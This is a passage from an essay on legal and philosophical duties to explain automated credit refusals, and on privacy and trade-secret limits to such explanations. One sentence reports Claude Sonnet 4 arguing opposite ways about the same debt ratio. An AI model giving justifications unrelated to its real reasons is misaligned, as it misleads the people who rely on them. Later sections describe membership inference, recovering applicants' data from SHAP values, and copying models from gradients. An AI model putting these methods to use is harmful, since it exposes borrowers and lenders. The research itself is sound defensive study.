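The second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample refusal letters. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the CFPB as saying that lenders may not rely on the checklist if its reasons do not accurately and specifically describe their own. Lenders might have thought it safe to tick the nearest item because Regulation B treats "proper use" of the letters as compliance.

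The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The status of the 2023 circular is less clear. The CFPB's web page for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* is now labelled "Content has been archived", which is not by itself a formal withdrawal.

The circulars interpreted existing duties, so their withdrawal did not remove those duties. Regulation B and its commentary still require lenders to give specific, accurate reasons, with no exception for complex models. But lenders no longer have a current, plain statement from the regulator that an unexplainable model is unlawful, and some may take the withdrawal as a sign that enforcement will be lax.

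### What the notices can achieve

According to the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the notices are meant to help prevent and identify discrimination, tell consumers why a lender refused them, and let consumers improve their credit or correct mistakes. Lenders have sent such notices for decades, but that does not show that the notices achieve these aims.

The example suggests that these notices work best for correcting mistakes. If a clerk had typed one year at the address instead of four, the words "length of residence" would give the applicant a reason to check the record. But the notice would include those words only if the lender compared applicants with the overall average. The notice is less useful to someone who wants to improve their chances, because the lender need not say what change would have been enough.

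A single notice also reveals little about discrimination. The lender must disclose a factor even when its link to creditworthiness is unclear, but does not have to justify using that factor in the notice. A recent immigrant could receive a lawful notice giving "length of residence" as a reason and not know how many other newcomers the lender had refused. Sargeant argues in *Mind the Gap* that lenders who know they must give reasons will be discouraged from discriminating in the first place. This is plausible for a lender that chooses its factors deliberately, but less so for one that does not realise its model is using years at an address as a stand-in for nationality.

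### Reasons outside credit

Colorado is extending the American approach to jobs, housing, insurance and other fields. Its broad 2024 AI law never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, while it faced industry criticism and a federal court challenge. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

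Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an organisation that refuses someone with the help of an automated system must provide a "plain language description" of the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. On request, it must also identify the system, its developer and the types and sources of personal data used. The statute does not expressly require the organisation to give reasons, but it directs the attorney general to write more detailed rules.

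The August draft of those rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), does require them, saying that organisations must describe the principal reasons "with specificity". A letter can meet this standard by citing the applicant's credit score and length of employment, but not by referring to internal policies. If the decision rested on a risk score, the organisation must disclose the score and the data behind it. If it rested on an inference, such as a guess about someone's social class from their job history and location, the letter must identify the inference.

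The draft also says that an organisation breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for the system's influence. This is essentially the position of the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular, but the draft would apply it well beyond lending.

Colorado's law adds less when a lender refuses a loan. A lender that already sends a federal notice need not send a second one, as long as the first also explains how to get information about the system and exercise the new rights. But Colorado's rules would also require reasons for some lending decisions that don't trigger a federal notice. The draft gives the example of a bank that sends a customer's card debt to collectors because a system has predicted that the customer is unlikely to repay.

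The attorney general must adopt final rules before the law takes effect, so the wording may change. Enforcement may also be light. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review, but individuals cannot sue under the law. Until 2030, organisations will usually get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees. That is very little for a state with thousands of employers, landlords and lenders, even though the law applies for only half of that year.

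Quebec requires companies to give reasons in any field, but only for decisions based exclusively on automated processing. A company must tell the person that it made such a decision and, if asked, disclose the personal information it used and the reasons, main factors and parameters that led to the result. The example applicant would therefore have a good claim to learn that the missed payment took off 3 points, which an American lender could leave out.

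### Accounts of how a system works

California's rules put more emphasis on describing the system, and some of that description must come before the system makes any decision. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business must give notice before or when it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must describe the categories of information that affect the output, how the business uses the output, and what part a person plays. Colorado's advance notice is much simpler, since a prominent public statement that the organisation uses such a system is enough.

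After a decision, Californians can ask what the system was for, how it processed their information, including its parameters, what output it produced for them and how the business used that output. For a system like the example scorer, the answer might include the score of 4 and the weights. But the rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. California's privacy act also exempts personal information subject to the federal law on financial privacy, which covers much of what loan applicants give a bank. The rules may therefore matter more to job applicants and tenants than to borrowers.

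South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loan applications. Companies must have a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, as far as this is technically feasible. That qualification could favour opaque models, since companies may have to disclose less about models that are harder to explain. The country's data protection law has also given Koreans a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions about themselves since March 2024.

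An article of Chinese law gives individuals a right to an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their rights and interests, and lets them refuse a decision made solely by automated means. It does not specify what an explanation must contain. A separate rule requires online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details of their recommendation algorithms with a regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Some of these details are published. The rule probably would not cover an ordinary lender's scoring model.

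### How much human involvement takes a decision outside the law

Suppose a loan officer sees the score of 4, looks through the applicant's file and refuses the loan. American credit law still requires the lender to give reasons, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. Under the newer laws, whether the applicant has any rights can depend on the officer's part in the decision.

California's rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law can still apply after such a review. It covers any output that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

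It is hard to prove what influenced a loan officer. In October, Colorado's attorney general proposed presuming that a system's output influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Crenshaw argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful officer may independently reach the same conclusion as the system.

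That is true, but the lender can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. It seems reasonable to make the lender prove its case, because it can keep such evidence and an applicant has no way of finding out what the officer was thinking. The Chamber also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as a simple cut-off. Depending on the wording, that could exempt a scoring formula written by hand, even if it decided every application.

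### A second look by a person

Under Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review", the reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. So even if the letter to the applicant is brief, the lender's reviewer must receive a usable explanation.

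Organisations must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which weakens the protection. A company that makes thousands of small loans could argue that reviewing each refusal would cost more than the loans earn. Applicants can also ask the lender to correct wrong facts, but not to correct a score or prediction. An applicant whose four years at an address were recorded as one could have the record corrected. The statute does not expressly require the lender to then recalculate the score, so the applicant would also need to ask for a review.

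In California, a business must either let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal to someone who can overturn it. Exceptions include some systems that only assess a job candidate's ability and do not unlawfully discriminate. In Quebec, people must have a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

### Britain's looser rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaces Article 22 of the UK's version with four new articles. Sargeant argues that they weaken the protection of people who apply for credit.

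The new rules cover decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". One complaint is that the act does not define that phrase precisely, although ministers can clarify it later. Sargeant fears that lenders will add a token human check to avoid the rules.

The act also removes the general prohibition on fully automated decisions and keeps the strongest restrictions only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. This category doesn't include income, missed payments or years at an address, so the example lender may automate its refusals by default. The government conceded that the change "could potentially lead to discrimination" but considered the risk proportionate to the economic benefits.

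This permission may change less for lenders than it appears to, because many could already rely on the old exception for decisions necessary for a contract. The act still requires organisations to inform people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Sargeant's more serious objection is that people may receive only general information when they need an explanation of their own case. British courts may take account of the CJEU's 2025 ruling on the right to an explanation but do not have to follow it.

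Sargeant proposes that the UK copy the American approach and require lenders to give reasons for every refusal of credit, whether a person or a computer decided. Lui and colleagues also want a statutory right to an explanation, but theirs would apply to automated decisions and cover the criteria and weightings the bank used. They argue that people cannot give fully informed consent to an opaque credit assessment beforehand, so they need an explanation afterwards to complete the process.

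Sargeant's version would be harder to avoid, because it would still apply if a lender added a loan officer to the decision. The version from Lui and colleagues would give the applicant more information, because American law lets a lender cite "length of residence" without explaining further. Parliament could combine the two by requiring lenders to give reasons for every refusal and to state how much each factor counted.

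## What explanations let people do: change, contest and judge a decision

Laws require explanations for different purposes. American refusal notices are partly meant to help people improve their credit, while the CJEU was mainly concerned with letting people contest decisions. A one-sentence explanation rarely serves both purposes. An applicant who is told "You would have got the loan with €1,000 more income a month" knows what to change, but not whether the lender was right to refuse.

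Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate three purposes:

| Purpose | The applicant's question | Information that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | What can I change before I apply again? | €1,000 more income a month would be enough |
| Contestation | Was this refusal a mistake? | The file says one year at the address |
| Justification | Should the lender be using this rule at all? | Results showing how well the rule works for newcomers |

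Recourse is about what an applicant can do to succeed next time, on the assumption that the refusal was correct. Contestation is a challenge to the refusal itself, which may have been wrong. Justification, as Huang and Grote use the word, concerns the use of a model on everyone. Few applicants can assess a model's reliability, so its developers and the lender have to show that it works. In contestation, by contrast, the applicant has to find the error, even though the lender may prefer that it not be found.

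Recourse also requires features the applicant can change, whereas a discrimination complaint usually concerns features they can't, such as race or age. A single counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

Selbst and Barocas (2018) object in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that advice on recourse shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the people who designed the rule to the person it affects. If the refused applicant would have repaid the loan anyway but takes a second job to earn another €1,000 a month, the applicant is working to make up for the lender's mistake.

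According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explainable AI is meant to help people assess whether a decision is justified. But Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) find in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the field has largely worked on recourse and neglected contestation.

### Why institutions might owe explanations

The philosopher Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, offers one argument that covers planning, contesting and judging the rules. It runs roughly as follows:

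1. People cannot avoid institutions such as courts, employers and lenders, which have power over important parts of their lives.
2. They therefore have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan around them, and challenge mistakes and unfair treatment.
3. Opaque rules threaten that interest, whether they belong to an algorithm or a bureaucracy.
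4. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
5. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. So institutions owe people explanations.

Vredenburgh defends the fourth premise with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 that required a personality test. Every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Behm never received an explanation, so knowing his score seems to have been enough to prompt the complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people do not have a lawyer for a father and would not see from the score alone that an employer might have wronged them. They need to know why the employer considered the test relevant.

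That is true, but someone who received the employer's reasons might still not know that those reasons could be unlawful. Vredenburgh largely accepts this. She proposes free experts, like the caseworkers who help people with welfare claims, and adds that an explanation cannot overturn a decision if there is no appeals process. The argument therefore supports combining explanations with expert help and a right of appeal better than it supports explanations alone.

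One objection to the fifth premise is that a simple explanation may leave out what matters, an accurate one may be too complex to use, and tailoring one to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh answers that institutions need only explain their general rules and the reasons for them. For example, an Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in periods when they had earned none. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without an explanation of their own case.

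This works well for a rule that someone can state in a sentence. For neural networks, Vredenburgh relies partly on simplified copies of the model, and says these explanations are possible and cheap to produce. The evidence that such copies are faithful to the model is less encouraging, since a copy can be wrong about the case it is supposed to explain. Vredenburgh also argues that when an institution distributes serious harms or entitlements, people must have the opportunity to understand how to meet its rules, and that the right to explanation forbids opaque procedures that deny them this. She treats credit as an entitlement, so her argument may support using interpretable models in lending more than adding explanations afterwards.

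*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. Huang and Grote describe another approach, based on medicine, in which independent institutions establish that models are safe. This would help justify a model, but it would not give refused applicants a way to challenge their own refusals.

### Explanations and intuition

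Many people also hope that explanations will expose bad rules. Selbst and Barocas describe the expected process, in which readers learn the rule from the explanation and judge it by intuition. Doctors could reject the rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients because they knew asthma was dangerous. Similarly, anyone who learned that a missed payment raised a credit score would suspect a mistake.

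Selbst and Barocas consider intuition a powerful but insufficient way to judge a rule. People can recognize rules that are obviously right or wrong, but machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed. One study, for example, found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. The pattern might be a coincidence, a sign of initiative or a proxy for something an employer is not allowed to consider, and knowing the rule is not enough to tell which.

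People also invent stories too easily. Selbst and Barocas disagreed, while writing about the image model that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies, about which animal had been pictured in the snow. They realised that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. Similarly, one of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study decided that a fault planted in the data made sense.

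The example scorer's point for each year at an address has the same problem. A long stay may indicate stability, but a recent move may have been for a better job. Only repayment records can show whether time at an address predicts repayment among the lender's customers, and they cannot show whether it is fair to penalise newcomers.

Selbst and Barocas therefore want a company to document why the rules are what they are, including the company's aims and the alternatives it considered. A lender might design a score to minimise defaults, to maximise profit or to reach people whom other lenders overlook, and nobody could tell which from the score's weights. This documentation would give a regulator or a court more to judge than the formula does, although the company would be writing about itself.

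### When a refusal is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would show that a particular decision was wrong. They judge lenders by the lenders' own aims and leave aside whether those aims are fair.

A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact that the lender cares about. Refusing a loan is normatively correct only if the applicant would not have repaid it. Nobody knows this in advance, so lenders have to work with probabilities. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows this rule:

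> Approve if P(repayment | the applicant's features) > τ

The left side is the true share of people with the same features who repay. The threshold τ (tau) reflects how much risk the lender has chosen to accept. In practice, the lender uses a model's estimate of that share and the facts on file, either of which may be wrong.

Suppose τ is 0.8, and 70% of people with the refused applicant's income, payment record and time at the address repay their loans. Refusing them all is epistemically correct, although seven out of ten refusals are normatively incorrect. If instead 85% repay but the model's estimate is 75%, refusing them is epistemically incorrect, even for an applicant who would have defaulted.

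### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors cannot show that either kind of error occurred in the applicant's own case, even if the applicant's intuitions about lending are right.

In one example, which uses German credit data, a model refused someone a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If two such similar applications should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. The counterfactual doesn't show whether the mistake is the refusal or the approval.

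The example shows what can happen but not how often. Freiesleben and colleagues chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and they let their model, a deep decision tree, fit its training data too closely. The model was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone.

Similarly, LIME can reveal a fault in a model's estimates without showing that the decision was wrong. Suppose it shows that a higher income lowers the applicant's estimated chance of repaying. The true chance might rise from 30% to 40% as income rises, while the model's estimate falls from 40% to 20%. But a lender that requires an 80% chance would still be right to refuse the applicant at either income.

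An anchor might show that the model refuses almost everyone who wants a long loan and has little in their current account. If people with large savings should get such loans, the model wrongly refuses some applicants who fit the anchor but have large savings. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the applicant still has not shown that their own refusal was wrong. However, their counterexample is a person whom the savings rule does not cover. If that rule is correct and covers the applicant, the refusal was wrong. The applicant can show this without the anchor, so this objection does not remove the paper's doubts about the usefulness of anchors.

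Günther and colleagues' informativeness theorems concern what an explanation reveals about decisions on other people. Freiesleben and colleagues add that an explanation may reveal an error in another case without settling the case the applicant cares about.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

They identify three kinds of evidence that give a lender reason to reverse a decision: wrong data, important facts the model ignored, and disagreement between equally good models.

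The clearest case for contesting a decision is when it was based on wrong data. If a clerk recorded that a loan applicant had lived at their address for one year instead of four, the applicant can prove the correct figure, and the lender can rerun the scoring model and get a score of 7 instead of 4. To keep refusing the loan on the basis of the score, the lender would have to reject its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data held about them and test the model on a limited number of other inputs.

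A refused applicant can also present facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job or proof that a bank's technical fault caused the missed payment. Freiesleben and colleagues show that with ideal predictions, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. Real lenders' predictions are not ideal, and the model has no weight for a job contract, so someone has to judge how much it matters. Applicants will also tend to present only the facts that help them. This kind of evidence is therefore likely to lead to a negotiation.

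The third kind is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose a lender could have ended up with any of 100 equally well-supported models, of which 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve. If approval is epistemically correct, 60 models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person:

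> chance of error ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

This limits how reliable the selection process is for this applicant. It does not mean a particular refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the correct decision, all 60 models that refuse are right. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to review a decision, but a proven error in the data is a stronger reason to reverse it.

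Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the right to contest in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, read with the rest of the regulation, arguably gives people access to all three kinds of evidence. The CJEU has not gone that far, and has never required a lender to train rival models and report how often they disagree.

### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote (August 2026) are also pessimistic about single counterfactuals but find more use for them, partly because they set a lower standard. In their sense, information supports contestation if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it would not be enough to overturn the decision. They also count discrimination as a ground for contesting a decision, a ground that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out.

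A counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination. If a rejected job candidate learns that they would have got an interview had they been white, that may be enough for them to demand a review, even if one more year of experience would also have got them the interview and would have been a smaller change.

It can be hard to find the counterfactual that reveals discrimination. A model might reject a candidate who is neither white nor male, and still reject them if only their race or only their sex were different, but accept them if both were. Finding this out requires testing both changes together. If there are five characteristics an employer is not allowed to consider, and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations to test. These tests can also miss indirect discrimination. Changing the refused applicant's nationality would not affect the example score, because nationality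 is not an input, even if years at the address partly stand in for it.

Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. For example, a clerk might record the wrong length of time for a loan applicant who has lived at their address for four years. The applicant might notice the mistake if told "you would have got the loan after two more years at your address", but not if told "without the missed payment, you would have got the loan", which doesn't mention the address. As Huang and Grote point out, asking people to check their records is easier and more reliable.

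A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan patient whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. The patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave the body with too much iron, so the usual reasoning does not apply. A counterfactual that mentions the diet would help the patient object only if they knew enough about iron and thalassaemia to see why it mattered.

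Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a caseworker. The refused applicant could ask, for instance, what the model would decide if they had lived at the address for four years, instead of relying on whichever counterfactual the lender chose to send. Nobody has yet shown that this works in practice, and the caseworkers would make it much more expensive than an automated letter.

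### Górski's case for justification

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that consumers need a justification of the decision, not an account of what the model computed. Unlike Huang and Grote, Górski uses "justification" to mean an argument about one person's case.

The argument rests on a distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to state the facts and the law and show how these lead to the result, but not to report their brain activity or mood while deciding the case. A judge who consults an expert witness also cannot simply write that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should likewise justify its decision rather than defer to the score. A list of weights or SHAP values is a technical report for developers, and giving it to customers creates a "regulatory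 fiction" of transparency.

A justification of the example refusal would set out the applicant's circumstances and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and use them to argue for the refusal. The applicant could then dispute a fact or a step in the argument. European consumer credit law gives applicants a right to express their point of view, and Górski argues that they need something to argue against.

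The main danger is that a convincing justification may be unrelated to why the lender refused. Górski accepts that language models could produce "seemingly convincing" justifications, and hopes to support them with logical rules written by experts. But even a sound argument from true facts can hide the real cause, because lending rules often allow either decision. In the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 made opposite arguments about the same debt ratio in two files, and a reader who saw only one file might have been satisfied with either argument.

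Judges are under pressure when they give reasons because they know that colleagues and higher courts will read them. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that a duty to give reasons puts no such pressure on a model, which also weakens the comparison with judges.

Babic and Cohen (2023) share Górski's low opinion of explainable AI, calling it "fool's gold" in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*. They consider interpretable models a useful alternative in some settings, and want any loss of accuracy weighed openly. With the three-feature scorer, the lender could give the applicant both the calculation that led to the refusal and an argument for using that calculation. With an opaque model, the lender should at least check that changing the facts named in the justification would have changed the decision.

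### Do machines face a double standard?

Human decision-makers are opaque too, since the reasons a loan officer gives may not be the ones that led to the decision. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more transparency from machines than from people therefore risks a double standard. This demand could also lead institutions to reject a tool that makes better decisions than their staff. Huang and Grote acknowledge that their proposal raises this worry, and leave open how much of a downside is tolerable.

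Human and algorithmic decisions can be held to the same standard of explanation. Vredenburgh's argument applies to any powerful institution with opaque rules, and American lenders must give reasons whether a person or a computer refused the loan. The objection that algorithms are held to a higher standard than people does not count against a duty that covers both.

There are also grounds for asking more of machines than of people. The law does not always require people to give reasons. Juries usually do not have to, but Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that jurors restrain one another by deliberating. A scoring model does not deliberate or worry about its reputation, so the lender needs some other safeguard, such as testing. A loan officer can also consider an unexpected fact, such as a job contract, while the model can use only its three features.

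How widely a score is used also matters. If one loan officer dislikes newcomers, the applicant can try another bank, but if many banks buy the same score, its faults affect the applicant at all of them. Vredenburgh makes the related point that explaining any one scoring model would matter less in a society that required banks to use several.

A model is easier to test than a person. A lender can run an application through a model thousands of times, changing one fact each time, but a loan officer cannot forget the application and judge it afresh. It is therefore reasonable to expect more testing of a model than of a loan officer, though this does not justify demanding an account of every step inside a neural network, which would be of little use to the applicant anyway.

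## Privacy, trade secrets and gaming as limits on explanation

An explanation that helps a refused applicant may also help other people copy the lender's model, cheat it, or learn about the past borrowers whose records trained it. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) lists all three dangers among the valid reasons a company may have for keeping a model secret. The dangers vary with the model. A three-feature formula is very easy to copy but reveals almost nothing about any one past borrower. A large neural network may be harder to copy, but it may have memorised some of its training data.

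### Who was in the training data?

Someone who already has a person's record may be able to find out whether a model was trained on it, which researchers call membership inference. Applied to a lender's model, this could reveal that the person once borrowed from that lender. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain illness, it would reveal the person's illness.

The attack works because many models fit their training cases more closely than new ones. Training tends to push the boundary between approval and refusal away from the training cases, so a small change to a past borrower's record often has little effect on the output. In that case, a gradient explanation of the record contains only small numbers. The attacker requests an explanation and guesses that the person was in the training data if its numbers vary less than some threshold.

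In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tried this on six datasets. Half the records they tested came from the training data, so a random guess about whether a record was in that data would be right half the time.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did the gradient attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 100% | 75% | Yes |
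| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetes patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 85% | 85% | No |

The last two models did about as well on new people as on those in the training data, so the attacker had little to detect. A lender can therefore reduce the risk by stopping its model from memorising past loans, which it should want to do anyway. The attack on photographs failed instead because gradients vary greatly from one picture to the next.

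Even where the attack worked, the explanation did not necessarily increase the risk. When Shokri and colleagues combined explanations with the model's predictions, the attack did no better than it did with the more revealing of the two alone.

Explanations that cite past cases are much riskier, because they show the attacker training records. For simple models trained on 2,000 records, Shokri and colleagues requested the five training records that most influenced each prediction. The five included the person's own record for 63% of the diabetes patients in the training data and 21% of the people in the census data. Unusual people were often more exposed. The figure was 100% for patients under ten, who made up 0.2% of the diabetes data. In the census data, it was 40% for Asian and Pacific Islander people but 16% for Black people, so belonging to a minority did not always increase the risk.

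### Counterfactuals and newer attacks

A counterfactual shows roughly how far a refused applicant is from the decision boundary, and this distance can also reveal whether the applicant's record was in the training data. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, needed only one counterfactual per person, though their attacker also had similar data for training comparison models. On records of home-equity credit lines, their best attack identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. On census and diabetes data, the attacks performed close to random guessing.

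Whether 5.13% is alarming depends on what share of the people the attacker checks were in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 were, the attack would correctly flag about 5 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in twenty would be right. If half were, about five flags in six would be right.

Later attacks have been stronger. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. It reports a result from *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026), in which counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference on recordings of brain activity from 58% to 77%. In 2019, attacks that used LIME did no better than guessing, but *XposedMIA* (2026) describes an attack that exploits LIME's local formula without needing the model's confidence scores.

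Some of this progress may have little to do with explanations. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on image models that used explanations to choose which parts of a picture to alter. A version without explanations also did much better than older attacks. They therefore want researchers to test each attack with and without the explanation, keeping everything else the same.

The most relevant result for finance comes from *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026). An attacker using SHAP values from a fraud detector was right 61.67% of the time. A real attacker would probably do worse, because Gul and Homayounvala deliberately made the model prone to memorising and gave the attacker the correct answers for some of its training data.

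An explanation can also expose the person it is about. The refused applicant's SHAP values are −1 for income, −1.5 for missed payments and −3 for years at the address. Someone who has these values and knows the formula and the average applicant can calculate the applicant's facts. Dividing −1 by the income weight of 2 and adding the average income of 3.5 gives 3, or €3,000 a month. The same method recovers the missed payment and the single year at the address. Oksuz and colleagues describe similar attacks on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, in which the attacker first sent in invented records to learn how facts relate to SHAP values. Leaving the applicant's facts out of a chart of SHAP values is therefore not enough to make it anonymous.

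### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result of a calculation, usually by adding random noise. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

> P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If it is 0.1, adding or removing one borrower can make no result more than about 10.5% likelier. Pawelczyk and colleagues give the corresponding limit for an attacker who sees counterfactuals, when half the people tested were in the training data:

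> accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε)) / 2

The limit is about 55% when ε is 0.1, 82% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 3. The guarantee therefore gives little protection unless ε is small, which requires more noise.

Engineers can add the noise during training by capping each record's influence on every step and then randomly altering that step. This changes the model, and usually its explanations too. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) found that explanations of privately trained and ordinary models were largely uncorrelated. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) reports that an ε of 0.01 spread importance across all the features and changed their order, although it calls the overall disturbance minor. An explanation that differs from the ordinary model's isn't necessarily wrong, because the applicant needs an account of the model the lender uses. However, *Trustworthy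 AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites experiments in which private training also made explanations much less faithful to the model.

The other option is to leave the model unchanged and add noise to its explanations. Gul and Homayounvala did this with an ε of 1.2, and their attacker's accuracy fell to 49.75%, no better than guessing. Eight of the ten most influential features stayed in the top ten, and the correlation between the feature rankings with and without noise was 0.793.

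That may be good enough for an analyst studying fraud, but it is a serious problem in a refusal letter. The refused applicant's SHAP values for income and missed payments differ by only 0.5, so a little noise could reverse their order. The lender might then name the wrong principal reason, or give a different one if the applicant asked again. Each noisy explanation also reveals a little more about the training data. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) presents a method that reduces this privacy loss by reusing explanations already released, but still finds that stronger privacy makes explanations worse.

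Private training is the better choice for applicants, because explanations computed only from a private model keep its guarantee without extra noise. Ezzeddine and colleagues cite research in which explainable boosting machines trained this way had promising accuracy. A lender could then tell applicants exactly how its model reached a score. Private training doesn't protect the lender's formula, because differential privacy hides individual training records, not the rule learned from them.

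### Copying a model from its explanations

Anyone who knows that the example scorer is linear can copy it from one score and one gradient. The gradient gives the weights. Applied to the refused applicant's inputs, these weights account for all 4 of the applicant's points, so the formula has no constant term.

An ordinary letter can reveal nearly as much. If it says that either €1,000 more income or two more years at the address would have been just enough, a competitor learns that the two changes count equally. If it also lists the points for each fact and the threshold, as a letter that satisfies EU law might, the competitor has the whole rule.

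Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker can also use gradients to reconstruct some neural networks. They studied networks with one layer of intermediate units, each of which is either off or responds in proportion to its input. Such a network applies one linear formula in each region of possible inputs, so the gradient is constant within a region and changes at a border, where one unit switches on or off. The attacker searches along a random line for two nearby points with different gradients. The difference between the gradients gives the weights of the unit that switches between those points, apart from their sign. After finding every unit, the attacker solves a set of equations for the signs.

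The number of requests grows roughly in proportion to h × log h, regardless of how many features the model has. Without gradients, it would also grow with the number of features. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 requests for gradients, compared with 1,000 requests for labels alone.

The proof assumes exact gradients and an attacker who can choose the inputs. A refused applicant gets one explanation of one real application, which is far less useful for copying a large network. But a competitor could submit invented applications or collect other applicants' letters. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack that used counterfactuals to copy an income-prediction model. With 1,000 requests, the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Another attack recovered decision trees exactly. Adding noise may not help much, since in one test it changed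 the accuracy of the copies by at most 0.65 percentage points.

Bauer and colleagues expect that what a credit-scoring company tells one customer is unlikely to stay confidential for long, and that this could make companies less willing to use highly opaque models. Customers may benefit from this, though the company may lose an advantage. Bauer and colleagues also argue that secrecy can strengthen a company's market power by keeping rivals and regulators from examining its scores.

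### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Dun & Bradstreet Austria cited a trade secret when it refused to tell CK more about the credit check. Austrian law generally denied people access to their own data when this would endanger a business or trade secret of the controller or someone else.

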